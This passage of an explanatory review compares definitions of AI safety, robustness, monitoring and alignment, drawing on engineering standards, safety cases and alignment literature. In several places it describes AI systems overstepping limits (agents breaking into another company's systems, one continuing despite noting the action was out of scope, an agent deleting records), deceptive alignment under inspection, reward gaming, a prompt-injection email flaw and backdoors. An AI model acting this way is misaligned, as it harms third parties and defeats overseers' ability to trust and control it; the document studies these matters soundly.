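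Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, widened the list again. They define safety research in machine learning (ML) as ML research that aims to make the adoption of ML more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare, extreme events. Their four headings are:

- robustness, or withstanding attackers and unusual situations
- monitoring, or detecting malicious use and unexpected behaviour in a model
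- alignment, or building models that represent and safely pursue human values that are hard to specify
- systemic safety, or using ML against broader risks to how people handle ML systems, such as cyberattacks

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) identifies monitoring and systemic effects as the areas where the scope set by Hendrycks and colleagues is wider than that of 2016. Their scope includes misuse, which Amodei and colleagues had left out. "Systemic" has yet another meaning here, since the heading covers tools such as automated cyberdefence and has little to do with jobs or institutions. Hendrycks and colleagues do discuss competition, but studying it falls outside their definition. They describe how Boeing took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep pace with rivals, and how two crashes killed 346 people, to argue for doing ML safety research early, while building safety in is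 still cheap.

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) lists priorities for technical research on general-purpose AI, drawn up by more than 100 people from 11 countries who met in Singapore in April 2025. It groups the priorities into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The areas overlap. For example, a filter that blocks questions about bioweapons could belong to development or control, depending on whether it counts as part of the system. The document leaves out policy research and states that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient. It also says that its definitions describe only how it uses the terms itself.

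The participants met again in May 2026, this time from 13 countries, and changed the list. They made societal resilience, previously a sub-heading under control, a fourth area because a year of growing misuse and malfunctions had convinced them that prevention alone was not enough. The list therefore no longer covers only the properties and handling of AI systems. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA would make people safer without changing any AI model. The participants also wrote a companion volume on AI agents and dropped the separate heading for metrology, the science of precise and repeatable measurement.

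The revised list still excludes policy research and narrow systems. It now gives self-driving cars as its example of a narrow system, so the Uber crash would not count as a case of AI safety under this list.

### Three ways to measure robustness

Robustness appears in every list since 2017, and it is the heading that researchers can most easily put into numbers. Suppose a model *f* receives an input *x* whose correct answer is *y*. A loss ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) measures how bad the model's answer is. In the simplest version the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Write p₀ for the mix of cases in the training data and p₁ for the mix that the model meets in use. E stands for the average. Researchers can then ask for three different numbers:

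- average loss on familiar data: L₀ = E[ ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) ], with cases drawn from p₀
- average loss after a shift: L₁ = E[ ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) ], with cases drawn from p₁
- worst-case loss: Lₘₐₓ = E[ max ℓ(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) ], with cases drawn from p₀ and the maximum taken over every change δ whose size ‖δ‖ is at most ε

The worst-case loss is the loss when an adversary sees each familiar input and makes the small change that increases the loss most. The researcher chooses ε, the limit on the size of the change, and how to measure that size. One common measure is the largest change to any single number in the input.

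An invented example shows how far apart these numbers can be. A pharmacy has a machine that sorts loose tablets into 5 mg and 50 mg, and its staff test two models on 50 tablets of each strength. Model A uses only a tablet's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every 5 mg tablet measures 0.50 and every 50 mg tablet measures 0.52, so the model divides them at 0.51 and makes no mistakes. Model B uses only the width, also on a scale from 0 to 1, and divides at 0.50. The 5 mg tablets measure 0.30 and most of the 50 mg tablets measure 0.70, but four of the 50 mg tablets are badly chipped and measure 0.40, so model B misclassifies them. Two others have lost a smaller piece and measure 0.51, just wide enough to be classified correctly.

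Then somebody changes the lamp, and every brightness reading falls by 0.02. The 50 mg tablets now read 0.50, and model A sorts all of them as 5 mg. An adversary who could shift each reading by the same 0.02 could do even more harm, because he could brighten the weak tablets while dimming the strong ones. He could change how model B sorts only the two tablets at 0.51.

| Loss | Model A (brightness) | Model B (width) |
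|---|---|---|
| Average on familiar tablets | 0 | 0.04 |
| Average under the new lamp | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Worst case, changes up to 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

A pharmacy that looked only at familiar tablets would buy model A.

Amodei and colleagues discuss a standard way to estimate the loss after a shift without new labelled data, which is to weight each training example by p₁(*x*)/p₀(*x*) so that inputs that have become more common count for more. The method assumes that each input still has the same answer. This is false under the new lamp, because a reading of 0.50 used to mean 5 mg and now means 50 mg. Model A was right on every training reading of 0.50, so the method would detect no problem there. Amodei and colleagues warn that nobody can test the method's assumption, so a system that relies on it could fail silently.

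Rare failures can also have little effect on an average. Hendrycks and colleagues list many unusual stop signs, such as one that a traffic officer holds upside down or one printed on a shirt. If such signs make up one case in 10,000, getting every one of them wrong adds only 0.0001 to a driving model's average loss.

Hendrycks and colleagues criticize the worst-case loss for a different reason. In 2021 much of the research on adversaries dealt with small changes, but real attackers have no reason to keep their changes small. Malware need not resemble any harmless program, and someone evading a copyright filter can rotate the picture. In the pharmacy, someone could file a 50 mg tablet down to the width of a 5 mg one. That is a change of 0.40, twenty times the limit in the test, so model B's score of 0.06 does not cover it.

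Agents make this harder still. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li et al., 2026) mentions a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, that let a specially written email expose private data without the user clicking on anything. A small change is difficult to define for an email. The paper also points out that a minor error early in a long task can cascade into serious actions later. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would look very reliable if the steps were tested one by one, but if its errors are independent, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

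### Knowing when the model is wrong

Amodei and colleagues wanted a model in unfamiliar conditions to often perform well and to detect when it is performing badly. None of the three losses measures the ability to detect poor performance. Hendrycks and colleagues made this ability a large part of monitoring.

One monitoring method is calibration, which makes a model's stated confidence match how often it is right. If a calibrated model predicts a 70% chance of rain on many days, it rains on about 70% of them. Operators can then use the model's confidence to judge when to overrule it. Another method is anomaly detection, in which software flags inputs or behaviour unlike anything in the training data. It can catch novel misuse as well as accidents.

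The sorting machine shows why flags need interpretation. Under the new lamp, the 5 mg tablets read 0.48, a value not seen before, so a detector flags them, but model A sorts them correctly. The 50 mg tablets read 0.50, which is familiar, so the detector doesn't flag them, and they go into the wrong bottle. A technician who inspected only the flagged tablets would find nothing wrong, but one who asked why half the tablets were flagged would probably stop the machine.

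Too many false alarms are also dangerous because operators can stop paying attention, so Hendrycks and colleagues want detectors that raise few of them. Suppose one prescription in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches it but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The pharmacist would check about 100 harmless prescriptions for every dangerous one, and she might read them less carefully as she went on.

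Monitoring also covers deliberately hidden faults. An attacker can train a face-recognition lock to work normally but open for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. Ordinary tests would miss this backdoor because the testers wouldn't know to wear the jewellery.

### Robust at doing what?

The 2025 *Singapore Consensus* calls a system robust if it continues to behave as intended under a broad range of circumstances, including unfamiliar inputs and inputs designed to make it fail. The 2026 revision kept this wording. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 instead defines robustness in terms of behaving *safely* across circumstances, and CSET's definition similarly refers to "safe limits". The two kinds of definition give the same result for many systems, but some systems are robust only under the first and others only under the second.

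A warehouse robot that stops whenever the lights flicker behaves safely if nobody gets hurt. But if its owner wanted it to keep moving shelves in poor light, it does not behave as intended, so it is not robust on the Singapore definition. The government system for tracking down dissidents could be robust but unsafe for the people it finds. If it still recognises people in fog and when they wear masks to defeat it, it behaves as its makers intended on unfamiliar and hostile inputs, which makes it robust on the same definition.

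Both definitions can use the same three formulas, because they differ in the loss ℓ. If ℓ counts departures from what the developer wanted, the stationary robot scores badly and the dissident tracker scores well. If it counts harm, the scores reverse. The choice of loss also determines what counts as progress, since an engineer who makes the tracker work in heavy rain has improved its robustness under the first definition and reduced it under the second. A company can measure departures from its own intentions without consulting anyone, but to measure harm it would have to decide whose harm to include in ℓ and how much to accept.

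## The safety engineer's definition: tolerable risk and assurance

Engineers who design lifts, railway signals and chemical plants had to decide how much harm to accept long before AI was a concern, and their definition of safety includes that decision. The definition appears in Guide 51, a handbook for people who write standards, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The third edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". The first edition's wording was "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". The change matters little, because the 2014 guide treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms.

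The guide uses "harm" in its narrower sense, covering only health, property and the environment. According to *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025), engineers have traditionally looked for direct, immediate and often physical harm, such as burns, broken bones and death. They also study subtler causes of accidents, such as a crowded cockpit display that overloads a pilot. Many people now use "AI safety" for a much wider range of harms, which is the creep in the title.

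The definition allows for some risk, as long as it is tolerable, meaning that people accept it in a given context, based on the current values of society. A test can measure how often a lift's brake fails, but somebody has to decide what failure rate is tolerable. Fearnley and Habli call this a value judgement and say that no universal standard exists, because the answer varies between industries and uses. It also changes over time, since people may stop tolerating an old brake once a better one becomes affordable. ISO/IEC discourage the word "safe", which the public tends to take to mean free of all danger, and prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

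### From hazards to a tolerable risk

Guide 51 sets out a procedure that the clinic could follow for its prescribing assistant. The clinic would start by identifying who will use the assistant and who will take the tablets, including people at greater risk because of age, disability or difficulty reading. Then it would describe the intended use and any "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use that the supplier did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. A tired doctor who pastes two patients' notes into one box is misusing the assistant in this sense, even without bad intent. The drug dealer's invented history probably counts as well, because the supplier could have predicted that some people would lie to get painkillers.

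Next, the clinic lists the hazards, such as a tenfold overdose or a drug the patient is allergic to. It estimates the likelihood and severity of each harm and decides whether the risk is tolerable. If not, it reduces the risk and estimates it again.

ISO/IEC rank the ways of reducing risk. The best way is to design the hazard out, for example by having the assistant choose from a short list of standard doses instead of writing a number. Guards come next, such as a program that blocks any dose above a maximum. Warnings come last and cannot replace the others, because users may not follow them. A chatbot's advice to check important facts is a warning, so it is the weakest kind of protection in this ranking.

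The clinic also needs to know how reliable a guard must be. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment, defines four levels of reliability, called "safety integrity levels" (SILs). *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a university text on the standard, gives the failure rates for each level. A level applies to one safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high, rather than to a whole plant.

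| Level | Chance of failure when needed, for a function needed less than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for a function needed more often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the assistant drafts a tenfold overdose once in 100,000 prescriptions, and the clinic issues 50,000 a year. That is one such draft every two years, or 0.5 a year. Suppose also that the health authority will tolerate one overdose reaching a patient per century, or 0.01 a year, and that nobody else checks the drafts. The guard may then fail on at most 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02 of these drafts, or one in 50, which is within SIL 1.

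The guard can be a simple, conventional program, so the clinic doesn't need to understand how the assistant works. But the calculation holds only if the assistant's error rate stays the same. If an update made overdoses 100 times more common, about one a year would get past the guard. The guard also wouldn't catch the wrong drug at a normal dose.

### Three thousand tests without a failure

The figure of one overdose in 100,000 has to come from somewhere, and testing is the obvious source. Suppose testers try 3,000 prescriptions and find no errors. Let *p* be the true failure rate. If the tests are independent, the chance of passing all of them is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

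(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

Statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper bound because, with any higher failure rate, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests don't rule out 0.1%. At that rate, a service with a million uses a day would fail about 1,000 times a day. Testers would need about three million clean tests to bring the bound down to one failure a day.

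On the numbers alone, 3,000 tests without a failure are just enough for SIL 3 if a function is rarely needed, and SIL 4 would take about 30,000. Functions in constant use are much harder to test this way. To show fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, engineers would have to run a machine for about 300 million hours, or roughly 34,000 years, without a dangerous failure.

The calculation assumes that each test is an independent draw from the same mix of requests that the system will receive in use. Testing three thousand slight variations on ten prescriptions would reveal little more than testing the original ten. The calculation also assumes that the testers recognise every failure and that nobody changes the system afterwards.

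Hostile users choose their requests deliberately, not at random. Suppose one wording in a million gets past a chatbot's safeguards. In 3,000 random tests, the developer has about a 0.3% chance of finding it. An attacker can keep trying until he finds it, then post it online. If 10,000 of the next day's million requests use that wording, the failure rate is 1%, ten times the upper bound of 0.1%.

Honest users can break the assumptions too. Suppose only 30 of the clinic's 3,000 test prescriptions were for children, and the assistant gets 5% of children's doses wrong but never makes a mistake with adults. It would have about one chance in five of passing every test, and its failure rate on this mix is 0.05%, which is within the bound. If the clinic then opens a children's ward and half of its prescriptions are for children, the failure rate rises to 2.5%, even though the software hasn't changed.

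### Why engineers don't rely on failure counts

Even without hostile or changing use, counting failures works better for hardware than for software. Khlaaf (2023) explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that hardware parts fail at random, so engineers can measure how often they fail. Software faults are systematic, meaning the same conditions trigger the same fault until somebody changes the design. Standards such as IEC 61508 therefore call for stricter software development methods at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). From SIL 3 upwards, for example, IEC 61508 highly recommends automated checks on error-prone parts of the code.

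These methods don't transfer well to machine learning. As Khlaaf puts it, a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, still current in July 2026, does not permit AI in safety functions. Lundteigen suggests this is because the training data specify the system's behaviour only implicitly, engineers cannot review a trained model as they would review conventional code, and the model may behave unexpectedly if its training data were incomplete.

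Engineers had similar doubts in the 1980s, when programmable controllers began to replace electrical relays. They worried that software would hide faults and be hard to verify. Industry then worked out methods for using it, which led to the first edition of IEC 61508 in 1998. ISO and IEC published a document in 2024 on ways to use AI in safety functions, and work has begun to turn it into a formal standard. The exclusion of AI may also be temporary, though the earlier controllers ran programs that people had written and could read.

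### Safety cases

After reducing the risk, the clinic still has to convince others that the remaining risk is tolerable. In many industries, engineers do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the evidence to the claims.

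The clinic's main claim might be that its prescribing service lets through no more than one tenfold overdose a century. This would depend on smaller claims about how often the assistant errs, how often the guard fails, and whether any prescription can bypass the guard. Test records and a review of the guard's code would be evidence. The clinic would also have to argue that the test prescriptions resemble the ones it actually writes. A regulator could then ask how many of the test prescriptions were for children. Safety engineers use "assurance" in this wider sense, which involves much more than being able to understand a model.

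In aviation or nuclear power, a safety case can stay much the same until the design changes. Lee and colleagues argue that AI systems don't fit this pattern because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Many tasks also have no agreed set of right answers to test against. And if a clinic rents its model from another company, that company may update it without notice.

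Lee and colleagues propose reusable patterns for these situations. For a system with no right answers to test against, one pattern is to assess whether it adds risk compared with the people or software it would replace. This is practical, but those people or software may never have been properly assessed either. Another pattern is to reopen the safety case when the model changes. They apply their approach to a government system that helps evaluate bids for contracts. One example can show that such a safety case can be written, but not that systems with safety cases cause less harm.

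They also build on a template by Goemans and colleagues for an "inability" argument, in which a developer uses tests to argue that a model cannot carry out certain dangerous cyberattacks. If the argument is sound, who uses the model matters much less. But the argument fails once a later model gains the ability, or if the testers were less skilled than the attackers.

### Safety in a setting

Each step of the clinic's assessment depended on facts about the clinic, such as its patients, its guard and the number of prescriptions it issues. The same assistant could be dangerous in a clinic without a guard, so safety engineers treat safety as a property of a whole system in use.

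*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, who taught that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Dobbe's later response to the *International AI Safety Report* gives an example of each. AI weather forecasts can be wrong without endangering a plane, because live measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes. A face recognition system can work perfectly for people who use it to persecute a minority. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common score for classifiers, also points out that accidents can happen when no component has failed.

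Dobbe calls his approach sociotechnical because it covers people and institutions as well as software. His 2022 chapter discusses a scandal in the Netherlands, where authorities using a risk classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. Many families fell deep into debt and lost their homes. In system safety, whoever or whatever controls a process needs a goal that includes safety limits, a model of the process, and ways to observe it and act on it. Dobbe finds that the Dutch system influenced decisions on the basis of illegitimate information, took no account of what an accusation would do to a family, and had no safeguards. With a more accurate classifier, the authorities would presumably have accused fewer innocent people, but anyone accused would still have needed a fair way to contest the decision.

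Fearnley and Habli report that Weidinger and colleagues went further in 2023, arguing that AI safety research should become part of safety science altogether.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, make a similar argument about misuse. A phishing email is an ordinary email that asks someone to click a link, and only the web page behind the link is malicious. The model that writes the email is not shown that page, so it could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They recommend putting most defences elsewhere, such as in email scanners, and judging a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do. They allow some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user does with them.

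A reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property* argues that it makes sense to intervene sometimes in the model and sometimes in the system around it. The two positions are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Better brakes make a car safer, even though nobody can tell from the brakes alone whether a journey will be safe. The phishing argument also depends on the model having little information about the task. An AI agent that writes the email and builds the fake login page has both in its context and could refuse, though a careful criminal might give the two jobs to different agents.

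### Systems without a fixed setting

If safety depends on the setting, it is unclear which setting an engineer should assess for general-purpose AI. People may ask the same chatbot to write a poem, draft a will and recommend a dose of medicine.

Khlaaf, who also argues that AI researchers confuse alignment with safety, agrees that nobody can assess a general model for every possible use. She proposes assessing each intended use separately, much as aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. To describe these uses, she borrows the "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, a written account of the conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as motorways in clear weather. For other AI systems, it would also cover who uses the system and whom it might harm. Khlaaf acknowledges that even for a defined use, estimating how likely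 an AI system is to cause harm remains an open problem.

Dobbe is more sceptical and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. He thinks it would make more sense in many safety-critical settings to build simpler systems that engineers can analyse.

Some hazards, however, depend less on the setting. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "downstream" for safety in a particular context and "upstream" for concerns that go beyond any one application. Its upstream examples include a model's ability to evade human control or explain how to make bombs. A developer can test for these abilities before anyone chooses a use for the model.

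Khlaaf's proposal suits a hospital that buys an assistant for one job better than a public chatbot whose users choose the job themselves. Guide 51 helps somewhat because it asks suppliers to consider easily predictable uses, even ones they never intended. A chatbot company can predict that people will ask about medicine doses, and it can assess that use without assessing every other one. Upstream tests could cover some of the rarer and more severe dangers. Uses that are both unusual and hard to foresee would remain a problem.

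### Yudkowsky's threshold

Yudkowsky uses "safe" very differently when he discusses advanced AI. He would call an AGI safe if deploying it carried no more than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. At exactly 50%, the expected number of deaths would be over 500 million, which no safety engineer would call tolerable.

But the engineering threshold helps a supplier decide whether a product is ready for use, and the supplier can always decide that it isn't, whereas Yudkowsky's marks progress on an unsolved research problem. He believes that an AGI built with present techniques would almost certainly kill everyone, and that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting the probability of that outcome below certainty. He also requires the AGI to be powerful enough to prevent other AI disasters, because a system that does nothing useful is easy to make harmless.

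People who share this view expect that a method good enough to reach 50% could soon do much better. They compare it to a circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time. The majority answer from about 13,500 runs of such a circuit will be right about 99% of the time, provided the errors are independent. AGI research may not work this way, because one mistaken assumption could undermine every safeguard built on it. Even if the comparison holds, it is a reason to keep working once a method reaches 50%, not to deploy an AGI at those odds.

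## Alignment and safety compared

"Alignment" and "safety" describe different things, though many people use them as synonyms. Engineers call a system safe when its risk is tolerable in a particular setting, whereas calling a system aligned means that it matches something. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) point out in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that any definition of alignment therefore has to settle what must match and what it must match. Researchers disagree about both questions.

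### What has to match what

One influential definition of alignment comes from Paul Christiano, who said in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP that a system is "intent aligned" if it is "trying to do what we want it to do". He was comparing the system's motives with its operator's wishes.

On this definition, the clinic's prescribing assistant can get a dose wrong and still be aligned. Misreading a decimal comma while trying to draft what the doctor wants is only a mistake. But the assistant is misaligned if it drafts large doses because its training rewarded fewer complaints, even when a large dose happens to be right. If the doctor prefers generic drugs and the assistant drafts a brand-name one because it believes she prefers brands, Christiano would still call it aligned, because it is trying to do what she wants.

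People disagree just as much about what a system should match. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six candidates and finds a weakness in each. They can differ, for example, on what shopping software should do when a man tells it to buy the cheapest coffee.

| The software does what... | What it might buy | The weakness Gabriel finds |
|---|---|---|
| he instructs | A ten-kilo drum of stale instant coffee | Literal obedience can defeat the purpose, as when King Midas got the golden touch he asked for |
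| he intends | A cheap jar that he will enjoy | Intentions can be misinformed, irrational or unethical |
| his behaviour shows he prefers | The jar and the cigarettes he always buys with it | People choose things that harm them, wish harm on others, or settle for little because they have never had more |
| he would prefer if informed and rational | The jar, and cigarettes only if he would still want them knowing the risks | A well-informed person can still want to harm himself or others |
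| is good for him | Decaffeinated coffee for the sake of his heart, and no cigarettes | Something can be in his interest without his having a right to it, such as stolen goods |
| it morally ought to do | Coffee from a farm that pays its pickers properly | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

Gabriel favours aligning AI with moral principles. Since people disagree about morality, he thinks the main task is to find a fair way to choose the principles rather than to discover the true ones. He also distinguishes minimal alignment, which means aligning a system with some plausible set of values and avoiding unsafe outcomes, from maximal alignment, which means trying to align it with the best values. A system could be "safe and reliable but still a long way from what is best", so maximal alignment requires much more than safety.

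According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), alignment commonly means making a system's goals, values and behaviours consistent with what its creators or operators intend. But scientists don't know what coherent goals or values today's most advanced systems have, if any, so in practice researchers study only behaviour. Many use a simpler working definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", which is very close to the document's definition of robustness.

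### What each definition assumes about goals

Christiano's definition applies only to a system that can be said to try. Something like an aim has to explain what the system does across many situations, though the system need not be conscious. Knowing the training objective is not enough to identify this aim, because a model may learn a different aim that happened to score well in training.

Two prescribing assistants might both draft the right dose whenever an inspector looks. One is trying to help the doctor. The other has learned that inspectors check its work, and it would start drafting overdoses if the inspections stopped. A researcher who looks only at behaviour under inspection would call both aligned. On Christiano's definition, the second assistant is misaligned even while its doses are correct, but the clinic would have to discover its aim to know this. Researchers call such concealment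 "deceptive alignment" when a system hides long-term or wide-ranging objectives from people.

The behavioural definition assumes that people have definite intentions, although it assumes nothing about the machine's goals. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects that nobody can observe an intention directly. The intention might be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. If developers decide what they intended only after something goes wrong, they can call almost any harm unintended, and calling a system "misaligned" then means little more than saying that it caused harm.

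Großmann compares this with negligence law, in which courts judge people by what they could have known when they acted. Suppose an AI system had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. People at the time could reasonably have called the system aligned. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, anyone who judges alignment by outcomes might have to call it misaligned. Großmann concludes that people should set the target in advance.

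Gabriel's candidates also depend on assumptions about people. Inferring the man's preferences from his shopping requires an assumption about how rational he is, because many sets of preferences could explain the same purchases. He may smoke the cigarettes himself or buy them for a neighbour. Serving his interests requires a theory of what makes a life go well.

### Four combinations

The table below compares alignment with safety, using one definition of each. Here, a system is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, and safe if it poses only a tolerable risk where people use it.

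| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | The clinic's assistant tries to draft what the doctor wants, and a separate program blocks overdoses | An assistant helps a stalker find his former wife's new address, as he asked |
| Misaligned | An agent in a boat-racing game circles for points and never finishes the race | Agents break into another company's systems during a test |

Gabriel describes a real case in which an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to score highly by going round in circles. This was not what its developers wanted, but it could do no damage because it could only steer a boat in a game. A system can also be harmless because it is too weak, like a program that tries to deceive people but lies so badly that nobody believes it.

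The break-in is also a real event. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR called the attack a "misalignment incident". One agent noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing the same.

An aligned system can be unsafe even if its operator means well. Suppose a hotel manager asks for a stronger cleaning product, and an assistant that is trying to help her but knows no more chemistry than she does suggests mixing bleach with an acid, which releases a poisonous gas. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues more generally that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical, so a system that promotes them can bring about bad results.

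In general, alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. It is not sufficient because the stalker's assistant is aligned but unsafe, and it is not necessary because the boat is safe but not aligned.

That does not make it unimportant. A seat belt is neither necessary nor sufficient for surviving a crash, but it still saves lives. Let *m* be the chance that a system is misaligned, *h*ₘ the chance that a misaligned system causes a serious accident in a year, and *h*ₐ the same chance for an aligned one. The total risk is

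*R* = *m* × *h*ₘ + (1 − *m*) × *h*ₐ

Suppose a delivery company's agent has a 10% chance of being misaligned, *h*ₘ is 30%, and *h*ₐ is 2%. Then *R* = 0.030 + 0.018, or 4.8%. Perfect alignment would cut this to 2%. If the company instead confined the agent so that *h*ₘ fell to 3%, and nothing else changed, the risk would be almost as low, at 2.1%. In both cases, most of the remaining risk comes from an aligned agent making mistakes or following bad orders.

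The combinations also change with the definition of alignment. If alignment means doing what is morally right, the stalker's assistant is misaligned, because it should have refused. Jha and colleagues describe an even wider usage, in which a system is misaligned if it creates, perpetuates or worsens undesirable trends in society. If every harmful outcome counted as misalignment, alignment would guarantee safety by definition, but nobody could use it as evidence of safety, because they would first have to check that the system did no harm.

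### Khlaaf's argument

In a paper that first appeared in March 2023 and came out again as a preprint in June 2026, Khlaaf argues that AI researchers have confused safety with system requirements, an ordinary part of engineering. She defines a system requirement as a statement of what a system must do to satisfy somebody's intent or needs. Value alignment means that a system's goals and behaviour match human values. Because Khlaaf regards intent and needs as human values, she concludes that alignment is one type of system requirement.

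Safety engineers, by contrast, start from the harm that a system could do even while it meets its requirements. Khlaaf illustrates the difference with a self-driving car:

- System requirement: the car must get into the correct lane for a turn it is about to make.
- Safety requirement: the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

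Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h and needs to move right for its turn. Another car in the right-hand lane is coming up behind at a legal 70 km/h, so it is closing at 20 km/h, or about 5.6 metres per second. If the self-driving car moves over with a gap of *d* metres, the other driver has to brake at

*a* = 5.6² ÷ (2*d*)

to avoid a collision, ignoring reaction time. With a gap of 5 metres, *a* is about 3.1, which breaks the safety requirement even though the car is now in the correct lane. It would have needed a gap of nearly 8 metres. A car that stayed in its lane and missed the turn would have failed the system requirement without endangering anyone.

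Khlaaf thinks that developers who equate safety with a system doing what they intend can neglect the harm that the intent itself may cause. Even if they intend to prevent harm, she argues, they need a risk assessment, because complex systems cause harm that nobody foresaw. She also criticises the argument that if people correct a model or label its data, the model is aligned and needs no further safety measures.

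Her two kinds of requirement overlap somewhat. Somebody chose the limit of 2 metres per second squared because they cared about other drivers, so the safety requirement also expresses human values. If a developer aligned a car with the wishes of everyone on the road, the limit would be part of its alignment target. But the developer would still have to discover that cutting in was dangerous and decide how much braking was acceptable. Asking passengers what they want from a car would probably not reveal either.

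### When a system's aims are a hazard

Khlaaf's example works well because a car changing lanes has few ways to reach its goal, and engineers can examine each of them. An AI agent has many more. The agent that sped up an online shop deleted customer records and used an old password, methods its owner had not forbidden because she had never considered them. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, warn that pursuing goals may lead agents built on language models to game their rewards, deceive people and seek power, and may make these agents particularly hard to oversee.

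An engineer who followed Khlaaf's own method would list a capable agent's harmful aim as a hazard and write a safety requirement against it. Alignment would then be a safety requirement for capable agents, though not for a boat in a computer game.

Harmful aims also weaken other protections. The earlier calculation allowed the clinic's guard program to miss one dangerous draft in 50, which was good enough because the assistant produced overdoses only rarely and by accident. An agent that wanted to get an overdose through could try 50 different routes. If each had a one in 50 chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would work is

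1 − (49/50)⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

Google DeepMind's safety plan treats a misaligned system as a possible adversary for much the same reason. Giving an agent harmless aims would also remove the hazard itself, and safety engineers prefer that to adding a safeguard such as confinement.

This is a strong reply to Khlaaf, but it covers only part of what people mean by alignment. An agent that avoids harmful aims and doesn't interfere with its safeguards could meet the safety requirement without sharing its owner's values or being much use to her. Jha and colleagues describe a similar idea, "takeover avoidance", in which researchers want the goals of highly advanced future systems to be compatible with people staying in control.

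The requirement is much harder to verify than to write down. An engineer can measure how hard a car brakes, but nobody has an equally reliable way to measure an agent's aims. The reply also does not make alignment sufficient for safety, because a more capable agent that faithfully served the stalker would be more dangerous.

### Keeping alignment, safety and assurance apart

Anwar and colleagues, who set out 18 challenges for making large language models safe and aligned, had already tried in 2024 to give each of the main terms its own meaning:

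- Alignment: the system is trying to behave as its developer intends. This is Christiano's definition with the developer as the person whose intentions count.
- Safety: the system is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms, given how people use it or are likely to use it.
- Assurance: any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned, such as tests of its behaviour or an understanding of how it works.

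Under these definitions, alignment can reduce safety, as Anwar and colleagues say. A developer with bad intentions could use alignment techniques to build a more dangerous system. The researchers also note that existing benchmarks cannot separate failures of alignment from failures of ability. If the clinic's assistant drafts a wrong dose in a test, the score doesn't show whether it was trying to get the dose right.

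Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of safety excludes intentional harm and leaves "harm" undefined. The government system that tracks down dissidents counts as aligned, and the harm it causes is not a safety failure either, because it is intentional. Their research agenda is wider than this definition, since it discusses surveillance, cyberattacks and warfare at length.

Treating assurance separately lets people describe a system as aligned even if nobody knows that it is. There are mathematical limits on checking for alignment. Großmann cites a proof by Agarwal that, for systems powerful enough to run any program, no general procedure can decide whether a non-trivial alignment property holds for every input. Agarwal also shows that a finite number of tests cannot generally establish this when the possible inputs are unlimited. These are worst-case results, so they don't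 rule out a proof for one restricted system with a narrow task.

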